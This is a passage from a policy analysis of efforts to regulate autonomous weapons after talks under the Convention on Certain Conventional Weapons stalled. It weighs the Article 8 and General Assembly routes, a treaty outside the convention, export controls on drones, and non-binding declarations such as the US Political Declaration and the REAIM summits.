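Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people must now look outside the CCW. They could first try to use its own rules. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had recommended a procedural alternative in case the parties failed to agree on a mandate, and in September Panama pointed to Article 8 of the convention, under which any party may propose a new protocol and a majority of parties can require a conference to consider it. The 70 parties that want negotiations are enough to call the conference. But it would have to adopt a protocol by consensus, as the original convention was adopted, so it could easily end as the November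 conference did.

The General Assembly offers a way around the veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of an agreement on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if the expert group produced a strong draft and only a few governments opposed it. This gives them a reason to keep negotiating in Geneva for two more years, but by then they may have conceded most of the draft's content to win over Russia.

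A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could start from the older and stronger drafts, or from the two-tier proposals of Austria and the Red Cross. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Costa Rica and many Latin American, Caribbean and African states would be most likely to join. But even some supporters of binding rules have doubts about leaving the CCW. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September that moving them outside the convention would deepen divisions. Pakistan prefers the CCW, where India has to be part of any agreement. Poland and the Baltic states have just left the landmine ban, which Russia never joined, and are unlikely to sign another ban.

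The treaty would therefore bind few of the armies that use drones most, but it might still affect the companies that supply them. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016 under social and commercial pressure, eight years after most of America's allies had agreed to a ban that the United States rejected. But old stocks remained, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine, which used them in its war with Russia.

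Drones would be harder to stigmatise than cluster munitions. Their cameras, motors and processors also go into civilian products, and a supplier in China may not know how the buyer intends to use them. The parties could ban exports of complete weapons and targeting software, and use customs records and captured drones to help check compliance. Checking one another's arsenals would be easier but less useful, because many parties would have no autonomous weapons to find.

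### Non-binding commitments

Threatened states have already accepted some political commitments. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and by late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Ukraine, Armenia and the Baltic states, but not Russia or China. Under the declaration, governments should review the legality of weapons, train operators, test systems in realistic conditions, and build in ways to detect and switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. It doesn't require a person to choose each target.

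A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague the same year. About 60 states endorsed its second statement, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the result. Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. Support has therefore fallen even for commitments that nobody can enforce.

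These commitments could still change an army's behavior where they match its own interests. No army wants its drones to attack its own trucks, so it has reason to test them and to include an off switch. A government that has promised to do both may find it easier to overrule a commander or manufacturer who wants to move faster. But the declaration doesn't ask states to give up autonomous weapons, and a state that expects to lose a war without them will not do so because of a political declaration.

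Neither the declaration nor the summits provide for inspections. Governments could make their promises more credible by publishing the rules their forces follow. In September the United States proposed voluntary exchanges about national practice. India wanted states to discuss how they apply the agreed text at home. Ukraine could publish its internal rule prohibiting fully autonomous operation and explain how the rule applies to a drone that has lost contact with its operator. Other states still couldn't check what happens at the front, but they could compare captured drones and witness accounts with a specific promise.

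A non-binding text is also the expert group's most likely result by 2028, because Russia and the United States both prefer voluntary guidelines. Norway and Switzerland have left room for an agreement that combines binding rules with political commitments. Such an agreement might pair a short protocol restricting the weapons that armies find least useful with longer guidelines on testing, software updates and records. On the last night in November, supporters offered a mandate for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, but Russia would not accept even that.
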